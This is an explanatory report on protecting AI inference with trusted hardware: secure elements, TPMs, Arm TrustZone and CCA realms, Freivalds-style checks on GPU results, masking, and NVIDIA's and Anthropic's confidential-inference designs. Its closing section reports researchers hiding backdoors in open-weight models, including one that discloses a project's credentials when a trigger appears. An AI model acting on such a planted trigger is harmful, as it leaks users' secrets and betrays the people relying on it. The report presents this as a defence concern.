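One reason developers avoid the strongest hardware is that it is slow. Many phones have a secure element, a separate chip that resists physical attacks better than the protected area of the main processor. On a Pixel 8, encrypting one mebibyte took 0.02 seconds in software, 0.42 in the main processor's protected area and 15.43 in the secure element. The delay would matter little to the insurer, whose app could hash each summary and have the chip sign only the 32-byte hash. Availability is a bigger obstacle for an organisation that doesn't choose its users' phones. Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% of Android devices had a secure element in 2023, against 96% of iPhones.

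Storing a key in hardware stops an attacker from copying it, but someone with full control of the operating system can still ask the hardware to sign with it. Blessing and colleagues call this limit fundamental. As with servers, someone with a stolen attestation key could sign false evidence, so the insurer has to check for revoked certificates.

### Ordinary laptops

On Macs, the insurer can use App Attest if the employees' software is up to date. Apple's developer session lists macOS 27 as newly supported. The same limit applies as on the phone, and it matters more on a Mac because the user is often also the administrator.

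On PCs, the device verdict from Google's service covers only genuine copies of Google Play Games for PC, so it is little help with the insurer's claims program on Windows. The usual tool on Windows laptops is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which Windows 11 requires. The TPM is a security chip, or an equivalent part of the processor's firmware, that keeps measurements of the laptop's start-up in registers and can sign them for a verifier, much as a TDX server does. An organisation that manages its own laptops can use these signed measurements to check that the laptops started with approved firmware and an approved system loader.

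A TPM stores keys and measurements and is too small to hold a language model. The model that removes the customer's name runs in the laptop's ordinary memory, which a clean start does not protect from an administrator. To protect the model while it runs, the device needs an isolated area large enough to hold it.

### Arm TrustZone

Most phones have had a protected execution area for years, although phone makers did not intend it for language models. Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly all phones, introduced TrustZone in 2004. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world, which runs a small operating system of its own. Software in the normal world cannot read the secure world's memory, but software in the secure world can read the memory of both. On Arm-based Android phones, the Keystore does its work in the secure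 world.

TrustZone itself provides only isolation. The manufacturer's software inside the isolated area determines whether a remote party can check its contents, and on Android that software attests to cryptographic keys. App developers usually can't add their own programs there. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) describes this area, the secure world, as a single area with fixed boundaries that typically belongs to the platform's vendor.

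Secure memory is also limited. *GuaranTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 16 to 64 mebibytes for OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world. The 1.2-gigabyte model that might label personal data on the insurer's laptops would need about 18 times the larger figure.

*FlexServe* (2026) describes a prototype that runs language models in the secure world of a mobile device. The secure world can borrow memory and the AI accelerator from the normal operating system and return them afterwards. On average, the prototype produced the first token 10.05 times faster than a simple TrustZone design and 2.44 times faster than an optimised one. Both comparisons are with other protected designs, so they do not show how much slower a protected model is than an unprotected one.

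Putting a model in the secure world may also weaken the device's security, even when the model fits. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code for running a model is large and likely to contain bugs, while the same secure world may hold the device's keys and its update mechanism. An attacker who exploited a bug in that code could reach those too.

### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

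Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) removes several of these obstacles. It adds two worlds to TrustZone's two. The realm world holds protected virtual machines, called realms, and the root world holds a small piece of firmware that controls the boundaries between all four worlds.

| Software running in | Memory it can reach |
|---|---|
| Normal world (ordinary system, apps and hypervisor) | Normal |
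| Secure world (manufacturer's protected services) | Normal, secure |
| Realm world (protected virtual machines) | Normal, realm |
| Root world (boundary firmware) | All four |

The processor enforces this with a table that records which world each small block of memory belongs to, and it checks every memory access against the table. Only the root world can change the table. Blocks can move between worlds while the device is running, so a realm can be as large as the device's memory allows. Separate firmware in the realm world keeps the realms apart from each other. The ordinary hypervisor still decides whether a realm runs.

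A remote party can check a realm much as it checks a TDX virtual machine. The attestation report has one part for the hardware and firmware and another for the realm, including measurements taken when the realm was created and afterwards. A model's owner can therefore withhold the weights until the realm passes this check.

GuaranTEE was an early attempt to run a model in a realm on a phone or similar device. In Siby and colleagues' design, the device fetches an approved realm image from a trusted third party and starts it. The model's provider requests a report from the realm, checks it, and sends the model over an encrypted connection. Apps in the normal world then pass inputs to the realm and read its answers through shared memory. The provider trusts the firmware that keeps the worlds separate but assumes that the device's hypervisor and apps are malicious. The paper does not consider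 side-channel attacks.

No CCA hardware was available in 2024, so Siby and colleagues used Arm's simulator with a 16-megabyte image-recognition model. Each inference took 361.6 million instructions in a realm, 1.62 times the 222.2 million it took in an ordinary virtual machine. They attribute the difference to the extra steps the hypervisor needs to manage a realm. Starting a realm took 26.6 times as many instructions as starting an ordinary virtual machine. The simulator counts instructions correctly but does not reproduce the speed of real hardware, so neither ratio measures the difference in running time. It also lacked the component that signs the hardware's part of the attestation report, so the prototype did not implement attestation. The prototype therefore tested whether a model could run in a realm, but not whether anyone could verify it remotely.

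GuaranTEE's inputs and outputs pass through the normal world, which is the larger problem for the insurer. A dishonest employee could change the claim before the realm reads it, or change the summary afterwards, without altering the model. At a minimum, the insurer would need the realm to sign its output.

CCA has been slow to reach devices on sale. *More Granular, Less Trust* (August 2026) reports using a simulator and a substitute board because current hardware lacked CCA. Servers are a partial exception. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* lists changes to Linux that enable realms on Vera, the company's new server processor. heise online's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider* reported in May 2026 that NVIDIA had delivered the first Vera systems to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle.

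Smaller hardware lags behind in support for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA development board for robots and other embedded devices, has a processor core that supports CCA. In *Enabling CCA on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor with Neoverse-V3AE CPU*, a post on Arm's developer forum, an owner reports finding no firmware to enable it. Mordaunt, an engineer at the Arm software organisation Linaro, wrote in July 2026 that work on the software was still under way. For now, the insurer can't plan its laptop or phone stage around realms, the protected environments that CCA provides.

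Realms also may not protect all the memory a language model uses. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, points out that a realm does not automatically include the memory of a separate GPU. An extension to CCA lets a realm check a device such as a GPU and then take sole control of it, but Linux developers are still adding support for this extension too.

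### Android's on-device AI seal

On phones, Google uses a hypervisor instead of new worlds in the processor. Ang and Jiang (2026) announced Android on-device AI seal on 7 October in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*. The system keeps sensitive AI work in a protected virtual machine, which Google calls a vault. A small hypervisor called pKVM separates the vault from Android, so the data inside should stay safe even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. The trusted computing base therefore includes pKVM but not Android.

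Several services share one vault to save memory and battery. The vault can currently hold a database of personal information, such as an index of the user's messages and calendar, but running models in it is still only planned. Ang and Jiang write that it will execute models through "future integrations with AICore", the Android component that runs Google's models on the phone. An assistant could then look up and summarise the user's appointments inside the vault, and only the final answer would pass to the rest of the phone.

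This would suit the part of the insurer's system that runs on phones, since a malicious app on an employee's phone could no longer read a claim while the model worked on it. But Google designed the vault to protect the phone's user, and the insurer also wants protection from that user. For that, the insurer would need to be able to check from its own server which code and model the vault had loaded.

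### From an approved device to a particular output

As Kiri and colleagues point out, attestation does not guarantee what a device computes afterwards. Suppose the insurer's app used an App Attest key to sign each summary together with the hash of the model file. The signature would reveal any later change to either, but it would not prove that the model wrote the summary, because a compromised operating system could have interfered with the app while it ran.

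Most research on protecting AI on devices has not aimed to show that the model ran properly, which is what the insurer needs to know. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defences were meant to stop people stealing the model. Theft is not a concern at the laptop stage, where the weights are public.

Kiri and colleagues built VECODI for both purposes on much smaller devices. Their test board has a microcontroller, a tiny computer used in sensors and appliances, with 192 kilobytes of normal memory and 64 kilobytes of secure memory. The microcontroller uses TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for such chips. The model runs in the normal world's memory, inside a region that the secure world locks against all other software. The model's code never enters the secure world, so a bug in it can't expose the device's keys.

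For each inference, the secure world:

1. checks a signed request, including a counter that prevents replays and enforces a limit on use
2. turns off interrupts, so that no other software can break in
3. opens the region and runs the code, which reads the sensor and then the model
4. locks the region again and signs a proof

The proof has the form

proof = Sign(device key, code ‖ counter ‖ model ‖ settings ‖ output ‖ provider's key)

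where "model" is an identifier for the model's data and "provider's key" is a public key. If the run stops early, the device produces no proof at all. The sensor reading itself stays on the device, which lets a verifier check a medical result, say, without seeing the patient's data.

An inference with a small image-recognition model of about 76 kilobytes took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than without the protected region. Signing the proof took another 230.38 milliseconds, which Kiri and colleagues excluded from this comparison because their baseline would have had to sign its results too. Compared with a board that signs nothing, the overhead is about 20%. The code that has to be trusted in the secure world fell from 34,865 lines to 1,523.

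VECODI assumes an attacker who controls all the device's ordinary software and communications and can copy its storage chip. Kiri and colleagues tried several such attacks, including replaying an old request and reading the protected memory, and the device blocked them all. They exclude side channels, induced hardware faults and invasive changes to the hardware, although a device in a user's hands is exposed to all three. The proof shows only that the approved code read the sensor's connection, so someone who could attach a fake camera to that connection would get a valid proof for a false picture.

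The insurer cannot simply copy the method to its laptops. A 1.2-gigabyte model is more than 15,000 times the size of the one on the board. VECODI also keeps interrupts off for the entire inference, which takes over a second even with the tiny model. A sensor may be able to pause its other work for that long, but an employee's laptop would freeze every time it summarised a claim.

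## Splitting a model between protected and unprotected hardware

VECODI could protect a whole model because the model was tiny. A language model is often too big for a device's TEE and nearly always runs slowly inside one. In 2018, processors with Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects part of a single program, had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. TEEs that hold a whole virtual machine have since removed that limit on servers, but they still run on the main processor, which is far slower than a GPU at the arithmetic in AI models. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, timed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a server. On average, it took 14 times as long inside a TDX virtual machine as on the GPU. It took 13 times as long on the same processor without protection, so nearly all the delay came from not using the GPU.

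The insurer can choose a GPU with its own protected mode for its rented server. Ordinary laptops and many cheaper servers have no such GPU, so researchers have tried to keep a small part of the work in the TEE and give the rest to an ordinary GPU that nobody has to trust.

Neural networks suit this arrangement because they spend almost all their computing time on linear layers, which multiply the data by a matrix of weights. Between these layers, they apply simple non-linear functions to each number. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which most later designs build on, reports that these functions account for about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image-recognition model. The TEE can compute them itself and send the multiplications to the unprotected hardware, provided it can check the answers without redoing the multiplications.

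### Freivalds' test

Rusins Freivalds published such a check in 1977. To check whether a matrix C returned by the GPU equals AB, the TEE picks a random vector r, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match.

Take A = [[1,2],[3,4]], B = [[5,6],[7,8]] and r = (1,2). The correct product is C = [[19,22],[43,50]].

- Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
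- A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

If the GPU returns 51 in place of 50, Cr becomes (63, 145) and the TEE rejects the result.

The test misses an error only if r happens to cancel it. In this example the wrong entry shifts the second number by r₂, so the test would miss it only if r₂ were 0. More generally, suppose the arithmetic takes place in a field of p elements, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime p, and the TEE draws each entry of r at random from that field. If a row of C contains errors, then whatever the other entries of r are, only one of the p possible values for the entry that multiplies a wrong number in that row makes the errors cancel. The chance of missing a wrong C is therefore at most 1/p, and repeating the test with k independent vectors reduces it to at most 1/p^k.

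The TEE has to keep r secret until it has the answer. Someone who controlled the GPU and knew that r was (1, 2) could return (45, 49) as the second row, which would pass the check because 45 + 98 is also 143.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The test takes 3n², because it multiplies a matrix by a vector three times. This reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of n/3. For n = 4,096, the factor is about 1,365, and the test takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

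Tramèr and Boneh saved more by relying on a model's weights staying the same between requests. For a layer that computes y = xW, the TEE picks a secret vector s once and computes Ws in advance. For each request, it then only has to compare y·s with x·(Ws). With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The TEE also no longer has to hold the weights, which cut its memory use for VGG16 from 550 megabytes to 36. Across several image models, they got 6 to 20 times the throughput of running everything in SGX. They tested each layer twice, which left a chance of less than 1 in 22 billion that a wrong result from a 50-layer network would pass.

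A pass is meaningful only if the approved program did the checking. The insurer would therefore still need remote attestation of the TEE, but it would not need evidence from the GPU.

### Why the test needs exact arithmetic

GPUs normally compute in floating point, which rounds every result, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. A(Br) and Cr add up the same products in different orders, so a GPU that had computed correctly would fail a test for exact equality. Slalom avoids this by multiplying each input and weight by 256, rounding to a whole number and computing modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. On the image models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

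The rounding seems to affect language models more. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues applied Slalom's arithmetic to one, none of its 100 answers matched the ordinary model's word for word, although both always chose the most likely next token. The answers stayed close in meaning, with an average similarity score of 93%. Different wording may be acceptable in a letter to a customer but not in a payout estimate. The researchers were comparing Slalom with their own method and used settings chosen for image models. Finer rounding might do better. They also cite a system for language models that lost at most 1.9% in accuracy.

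### Checking attention

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The model uses fixed weights to compute a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them lists of numbers, and Slalom's method can check that step. The model then compares every query with every key and uses the results to mix the values:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row.

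These shortcuts do not work for attention. Q and K both depend on the user's text, so the TEE cannot prepare a check in advance. Freivalds' test does not apply to the exponentials in the softmax, which are not linear. The table of scores also grows with the square of the text's length. A prompt of 6,000 tokens produces 36 million scores per table, and the model builds many such tables in every layer. A Slalom-style design has to move each table from the GPU to the TEE for the softmax and send the result back.

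*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) proposes leaving the whole chain on the GPU and checking it afterwards. The GPU computes the scores, the exponentials E and the product U = EV, and returns E and U. The TEE checks both, sums each row of E and divides the matching row of U by that sum.

The TEE checks the exponentials using the rule that eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ. For each row, it has one secret whole number per score. It raises each returned exponential to the power of the matching secret number, multiplies the results together and takes the logarithm. The answer should equal the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its secret number. For example, if the scores are 0.5 and 1 and the secret numbers are 3 and 2, the sum is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and the correct exponentials (1.6487 and 2.7183) also give 3.5. If the GPU returned 2.8 for the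 second exponential, the logarithm would be 3.56.

The TEE combines the keys, using the secret numbers as multipliers, and then multiplies the combined key by the query, so it never has to build the table of scores for this. The comparison therefore catches a wrong score as well as a wrong exponential, and each row needs one logarithm instead of thousands of exponentials.

To check U, the TEE uses a version of Freivalds' test for floating point. It draws a random vector w from a normal distribution, compares E(Vw) with Uw, and accepts the result if no entry differs by more than a tolerance ε. The chance that an error passes is at most

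2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where σ is the size of the error in the worst row and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error 100 times the tolerance has less than a 1% chance of passing once. One equal to the tolerance has a 68% chance of passing once and about a 2% chance of passing ten times in a row. Much smaller errors pass nearly every time, so the test shows that a result is close to correct, while Slalom's shows that it is exactly correct.

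Chen and colleagues set the tolerance at twice the largest discrepancy they saw in honest runs, and ran each check ten times. These are their timings for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters:

| Work on the GPU's results | Redone in the TEE | Checked in the TEE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials, 6,000-token prompt | 2.34 s | 0.12 s | 19.5 times |
| U, 6,000-token prompt | 0.41 s | 0.036 s | 11.4 times |
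| Exponentials, one new token after 10,000 | 7.34 ms | 0.45 ms | 16.3 times |
| U, one new token after 10,000 | 3.73 ms | 0.27 ms | 13.8 times |

In 1,000 trials of each check, the TEE caught every planted error, and it rejected none of 1,000 honest runs. The planted errors were random changes of at least 0.01 to the returned numbers. The trials did not cover the harder case of an attacker who knows the tolerance and tries to stay under it. Despite the tolerance, four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters picked the same next token as ordinary inference every time in honest runs.

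With a 6,000-token prompt, the new design produced its first token 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than a Slalom-style split and 3.1 to 5.2 times sooner than running the whole model in the TEE. When generating 10,000 tokens, it was 3.9 to 5.4 times faster than the Slalom-style split and 2.2 to 3.2 times faster than the TEE alone. On long outputs, the Slalom-style split was therefore slower than running the whole model in the TEE without a GPU.

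Part of the reason is that the researchers let the GPU store the keys and values of only 2,000 tokens. The rest stayed in the TEE's memory, so the older design had to move data across the boundary for every new token. Chen and colleagues have the TEE work on some of the stored tokens while the GPU handles others. U and the row totals are both sums over earlier tokens, so the TEE can add the two parts together. Sharing the work was up to 1.7 times faster than sending everything to the GPU.

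They ran the tests on a TDX server with an NVIDIA H20 GPU but gave no timings for an unprotected run, so it is unclear how much time the checking adds. It is certainly faster than a full cryptographic proof of the same computation, which took roughly a hundred times as long. To use this method, an employee's laptop would need a TEE that the insurer can attest.

### Hiding the claim from the GPU

Checking a multiplication does not hide the numbers in it, so whoever controls the GPU could still copy the burst-pipe claim. Chen and colleagues leave this problem open.

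Slalom hides the data by adding a random mask before they leave the TEE. Suppose a layer multiplies the input x = (5,7) by the matrix A from the earlier example. The TEE chooses a mask m = (10,3) and computes Am = (16,42) in advance. It sends the GPU x + m = (15,10) and gets back (35,85). Subtracting Am gives (19,43), which is Ax. If the TEE draws the mask at random from the whole field and uses it only once, the GPU's owner learns nothing about x from the masked input.

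Preparing Am takes as much work as the multiplication it protects, so masking only moves the slow work to a quiet period. That could suit an insurer whose servers are idle at night. With both masking and checking, Slalom was 4 to 11 times faster than SGX alone. The method does not hide the weights, because the GPU needs them to do the multiplication.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the data that a split design sends to the GPU. Without masks, its reconstructions averaged about 80% similarity in meaning to the originals, rising to almost 90% after GPT-5.4 tidied up the text. With masks, similarity fell to about 5%, and tidying did not help. For the insurer, an unmasked split would effectively show most of the claim to whoever runs the GPU.

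Their own design masks the data with random noise in ordinary floating point, which avoids Slalom's rounding to whole numbers. Too much noise causes a loss of numerical precision, so the amount must balance privacy against accuracy. At one setting, 84 of 100 answers were identical to the ordinary model's, and with a tenth of that noise all 100 were. The formal privacy guarantee at the lower noise level is weak, but their reconstruction attack failed even with far less noise, which is stronger evidence that the data is protected. The masked split took 8.4 times as long as the GPU alone, compared with 14 times for the TEE alone.

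Batan Arachchige and colleagues do not check the GPU's results. They assume that its operator may try to read the data but will follow the procedure, because a service provider has a reputation to protect. An insurer worried about altered payouts could not assume that. TwinShield aims to hide the data and check the results, including for attention, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that its method of hiding the non-linear steps has no security proof.

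### Choosing which layers stay inside

Other designs keep the layers that would reveal the most entirely in the TEE. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) is designed to stop people stealing a model from a device. According to its list of components, the protected SGX enclave holds the layers that produce queries, keys and values, the attention multiplication, the feed-forward layers and any LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. The GPU handles the activation functions, the additions and the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

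SecureInfer produced 8.44 tokens a second, compared with 17.40 on the GPU alone and 1.81 in the TEE alone. The test used a LLaMA-2 model cut down to four layers, so a full-sized model might perform differently. It is also unclear what ran where, because the paper's abstract puts the non-linear layers in the TEE and most matrix multiplication on the GPU, while its list of what runs where is nearly the reverse. If the list is right, the TEE did most of the heavy computation, and the speed-up over the TEE alone is hard to explain.

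The security tests also leave much unresolved. Nayan and colleagues measured how well an attacker could copy the model by sending it questions, and part of their defence was to make its outputs slightly less precise. A TEE does not prevent this kind of copying. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had only an ordinary user's access, but the insurer's employee may have administrator access to the laptop.

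*TensorShield* (2025), another on-device design, keeps only selected weights and intermediate data in the trusted execution environment. It reports running 5.85 times faster than earlier schemes on average, but that figure depends on having chosen the right parts to protect.

Wang and Habib's *Protect Data Confidentiality for On-device Machine Learning through Split Inference* addresses a different risk, that the model itself may leak the data an app gives it. Their design runs the first layers in one enclave, the last layers in another, and the layers between them outside the enclaves. The app attests both enclaves and encrypts its data for the first. The prototype uses Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors, and MobileNet, a small image-recognition model.

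Wang and Habib's design added 71% to the time for one inference with the largest version of the model, 133% with the middle one and 430% with the smallest. The layers ran at almost normal speed. Most of the extra time went on encrypting the image and sending it to the first enclave. This took about as long for every model size, so it added the largest percentage to the smallest model. Wang and Habib say their design beats earlier ones, which had overheads of 142% to 577%, but those figures come from other models. Their own figures come from an emulator, so they are a rough guide to a real device.

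The design assumes that an attacker who sees the output of the first layers cannot reconstruct the input without knowing those layers' weights. That assumption fails for the insurer's laptop model, because anyone can download its weights. Wang and Habib accept that reconstruction attacks are possible and point to existing defences, which they did not test. They also do not address integrity, so a dishonest employee could change the data in the middle layers unnoticed.

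### Recovering a model from its exposed part

If the weights are secret, a split design has to disguise them before sending them to the GPU, which is harder than disguising the input. The TEE can prepare the correction for an input mask in advance because the weights stay the same, but the correction for a mask on the weights depends on the input, which changes with every request. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a fully random mask, computing this correction takes as long as the original multiplication. Using the GPU would then save no time.

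Designers have therefore used disguises that the TEE can undo more quickly, such as shuffling the columns of the weight matrix, rescaling them or adding a mask with a simple structure. These disguises leave patterns in the data the GPU receives. Zhou and colleagues found a weakness shared by three schemes published in 2025 and used it to build working copies of the protected models. The attack requires that the owner adapted the model from a public one, which is common, and that the attacker has a little data for the model's task. Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise that defeated the attack, but they tested it against no other attacks and do not claim that it is secure in general.

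Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, one of the same three schemes, with a different attack. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines designs that save time by drawing their masks from a small set prepared in advance, and shows that reusing the set allows all of a model's weights to be recovered. Slalom uses each mask only once to prevent that sort of leak.

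These attacks matter most to a company that wants to put a closed model on a customer's device, because the company cannot take the weights back once someone has copied them.

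## Running a provider's model on a customer's machines

The insurer's letter-writing model runs on its provider's servers, so every claim has to leave the insurer's control. The provider could instead install the model in the insurer's own data centre, as Google does for some Gemini customers. The provider would then worry about the security of its weights, because the insurer administers the machines, and the insurer would worry about the security of its data. The main proposals keep the whole model inside a TEE with a protected GPU, rather than splitting it. The provider delivers the weights encrypted and releases the key only after the machine has passed attestation.

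The weights have to be readable somewhere, because the model multiplies the data by them. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but it is not yet practical at this scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper distinguishes the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that runs the machines, and assumes that neither owner wants to trust anyone else. Here the insurer would both own the data and run the machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that the model owner's software may be malicious and try to break out of its virtual machine, which would endanger whoever runs the servers.

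NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design compares three arrangements. A cloud service protects the provider's model, open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. NVIDIA sells the GPUs that the last arrangement needs. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reports that the company has been a main promoter and beneficiary of the idea that countries should own their AI.

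### NVIDIA's reference architecture

The design is a reference architecture, a blueprint that other companies can build from. NVIDIA last updated it on 1 June 2026 and named it *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*. With the insurer as the customer, the steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* are:

1. The provider builds and signs a virtual machine image containing its software, and encrypts the weights. It places the decryption key in a key-management system on the insurer's premises, along with a policy that sets the conditions for releasing it.
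2. The insurer's IT staff prepare the server's firmware, put the GPU in protected mode and start the virtual machine from the provider's image.
3. The verifier sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine returns evidence from the processor and the GPU, tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values.
5. A key broker confirms who is asking and that the verifier accepted the evidence, then sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
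6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The virtual machine image contains only what the model needs to run and does not allow remote logins, according to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*. The encrypted weights can be included in the image, kept on the insurer's storage or downloaded, since they cannot be read without the key. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can read the weights, prompts, answers or intermediate results to be inside the attested virtual machine.

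NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties. These four matter most to the insurer:

| Party | Controls | Must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, virtual machine image, conditions for key release | Access to the insurer's systems, stored data or logs |
| Insurer's claims managers | Who may use the model, which data go in, retention of records | Unencrypted weights or keys |
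| Insurer's IT staff | Servers, firmware, network, starting the virtual machine | Unencrypted weights, keys or the running machine's memory |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements and the rules for checking evidence | Administration of the server, by default |

The separation in the last row matters because the provider's key is in the insurer's building. If the same employees ran the servers and the key service, they might approve a virtual machine of their own and have the key sent to it. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator. In the version that NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes, the provider therefore controls the policy on the model's key, while the customer controls the infrastructure. Fortanix, which sells key-management software, supplies the verifier and the key service, either online or on the customer's premises.

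Logging has to balance fixing faults against keeping data secret. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says that logging of prompts and answers should be off by default. The provider decides which events its software emits, and the insurer's IT staff decide whether to collect them. For each attestation and key release, the security log records the virtual machine's identity, the image version, the measurement, the policy version, the time, the decision and the reason for any refusal. It contains no prompts, keys or customer data. The insurer could use these entries to establish which approved image received the key on a given day, but not what the model wrote to a given claimant. To keep a record of that, it would have to save the letters in its own claims application.

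When a check fails, the virtual machine gets no key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* gives this result for an unapproved image, a changed number of virtual processors, a GPU outside its protected mode and out-of-date certificate data. The same happens if the key service is down, so an outage could stop the insurer from writing letters even without an attack. In an emergency, IT staff can restart or replace the virtual machine, but this doesn't give them the key or access to what is inside. If their repair changes a measured component, the machine gets no key until someone reviews and approves the new measurement.

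Routine maintenance can also lock the model. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new approved values after updates to firmware, drivers or the image, so the insurer and the provider would have to agree on a schedule for security patches.

### What the provider's image could do

NVIDIA's threat model excludes malicious images supplied by the provider, which is the most important exclusion for the insurer. Such an image would pass attestation even if it copied the insurer's claims. For code that handles customers' data, NVIDIA suggests that the parties may still want a source review, an outside audit or evidence of reproducible builds, which let someone else rebuild the image and get the same hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly note that the data's owner has to trust the model's owner unless it can audit how its data move through the software. The insurer has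 one defence that needs no cooperation. It runs the network, so it can block every outgoing connection except the few that attestation and key release require.

The provider also has to worry about a customer opening the server, and NVIDIA's design is not meant to protect against physical attacks. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, the top two of which are meant to resist the most capable state-backed thieves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, one of RAND's conditions for those two levels is that the TEE includes protection against physical attack. A provider that needed either level could not rely on NVIDIA's design alone.

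Outsiders have trouble checking the GPU's part of the protection because NVIDIA has not published full specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how it works from scattered sources. The slides *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, while calling the technology a major step forward, report that it encrypts bulk data but not always the information around that data.

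According to NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions*, the provider must also build, secure, measure and update a whole operating system image, and the customer must write its own tools to spread the work over many virtual machines. NVIDIA has a separate design for Kubernetes, which can spread the work itself. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA advertises "near-native performance" in protected mode, but Schambach and colleagues found much larger overheads on the H200, so a buyer has reason to test with its own workload.

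### Anthropic's trusted loader

Under NVIDIA's rule, the entire program that runs the model belongs inside the measured image, and every change to it needs a new approval. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explores a design with a much smaller trusted part. Most of the inference server is untrusted and handles only encrypted data. A small program called the loader, running in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chip, and encrypts the answer before returning it. Engineers can change the rest of the server freely without putting the secrets at risk.

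The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and the build system signs only code that several engineers have reviewed. A TPM measures each stage of the loader's start-up, and a keyserver releases the decryption keys if the measurements match the expected values. The user's prompt appears in plain text in one other place, the API server, which turns it into tokens and encrypts it again. Anthropic considers that server's security equally important but does not describe it.

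This design, as it stands, would not suit the insurer's data centre. Not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, and the methods for sharing encrypted memory with them were still immature, so Anthropic relied on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. The insurer would control both in its own data centre. The loader can protect weights from an intruder elsewhere in the inference server, but a customer who runs the hypervisor would be harder to defend against. Anthropic described the work as early research and had not settled on a product.

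### Where the model came from

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, guidance from 4 September 2026, separates trust in a machine from trust in the files it loads. Attestation shows whether the machine and its software are in an approved state. Provenance, which is signed evidence of where a file came from and how it was built, applies to the weights, tool descriptions and document indexes. An approved machine can load a poisoned model, and a compromised machine can run a genuine one. Microsoft, which sells cloud services and security software, advises requiring both attestation and provenance before releasing anything sensitive.

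The first of these could happen with the insurer's payout model. Suppose the insurer downloads the open weights from a site where somebody has uploaded an altered copy. If the insurer hashes that copy and writes the hash into its approved program, every later attestation will pass even though the program is running the altered model.

Altering a model in this way takes few resources. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared while the model was running in a coding tool, the model disclosed the project's credentials. In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.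 Testing the payout model on old claims would probably not reveal such a change, since the trigger might never appear in them. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper that Help Net Security summarises, therefore advise checking a model's signature before testing its behaviour, and recording an unsigned model as an open risk.

A publisher signs a model by hashing its weights and signing the hash. Sharif has submitted a draft format for this to the IETF, but it is an individual proposal and not a standard. Quantising a model stores its weights in fewer bits, which might let the insurer fit a better model on its laptops. It also changes the hash, so the publisher's original signature no longer matches. The draft includes a second signed record that links the quantised copy to the original.

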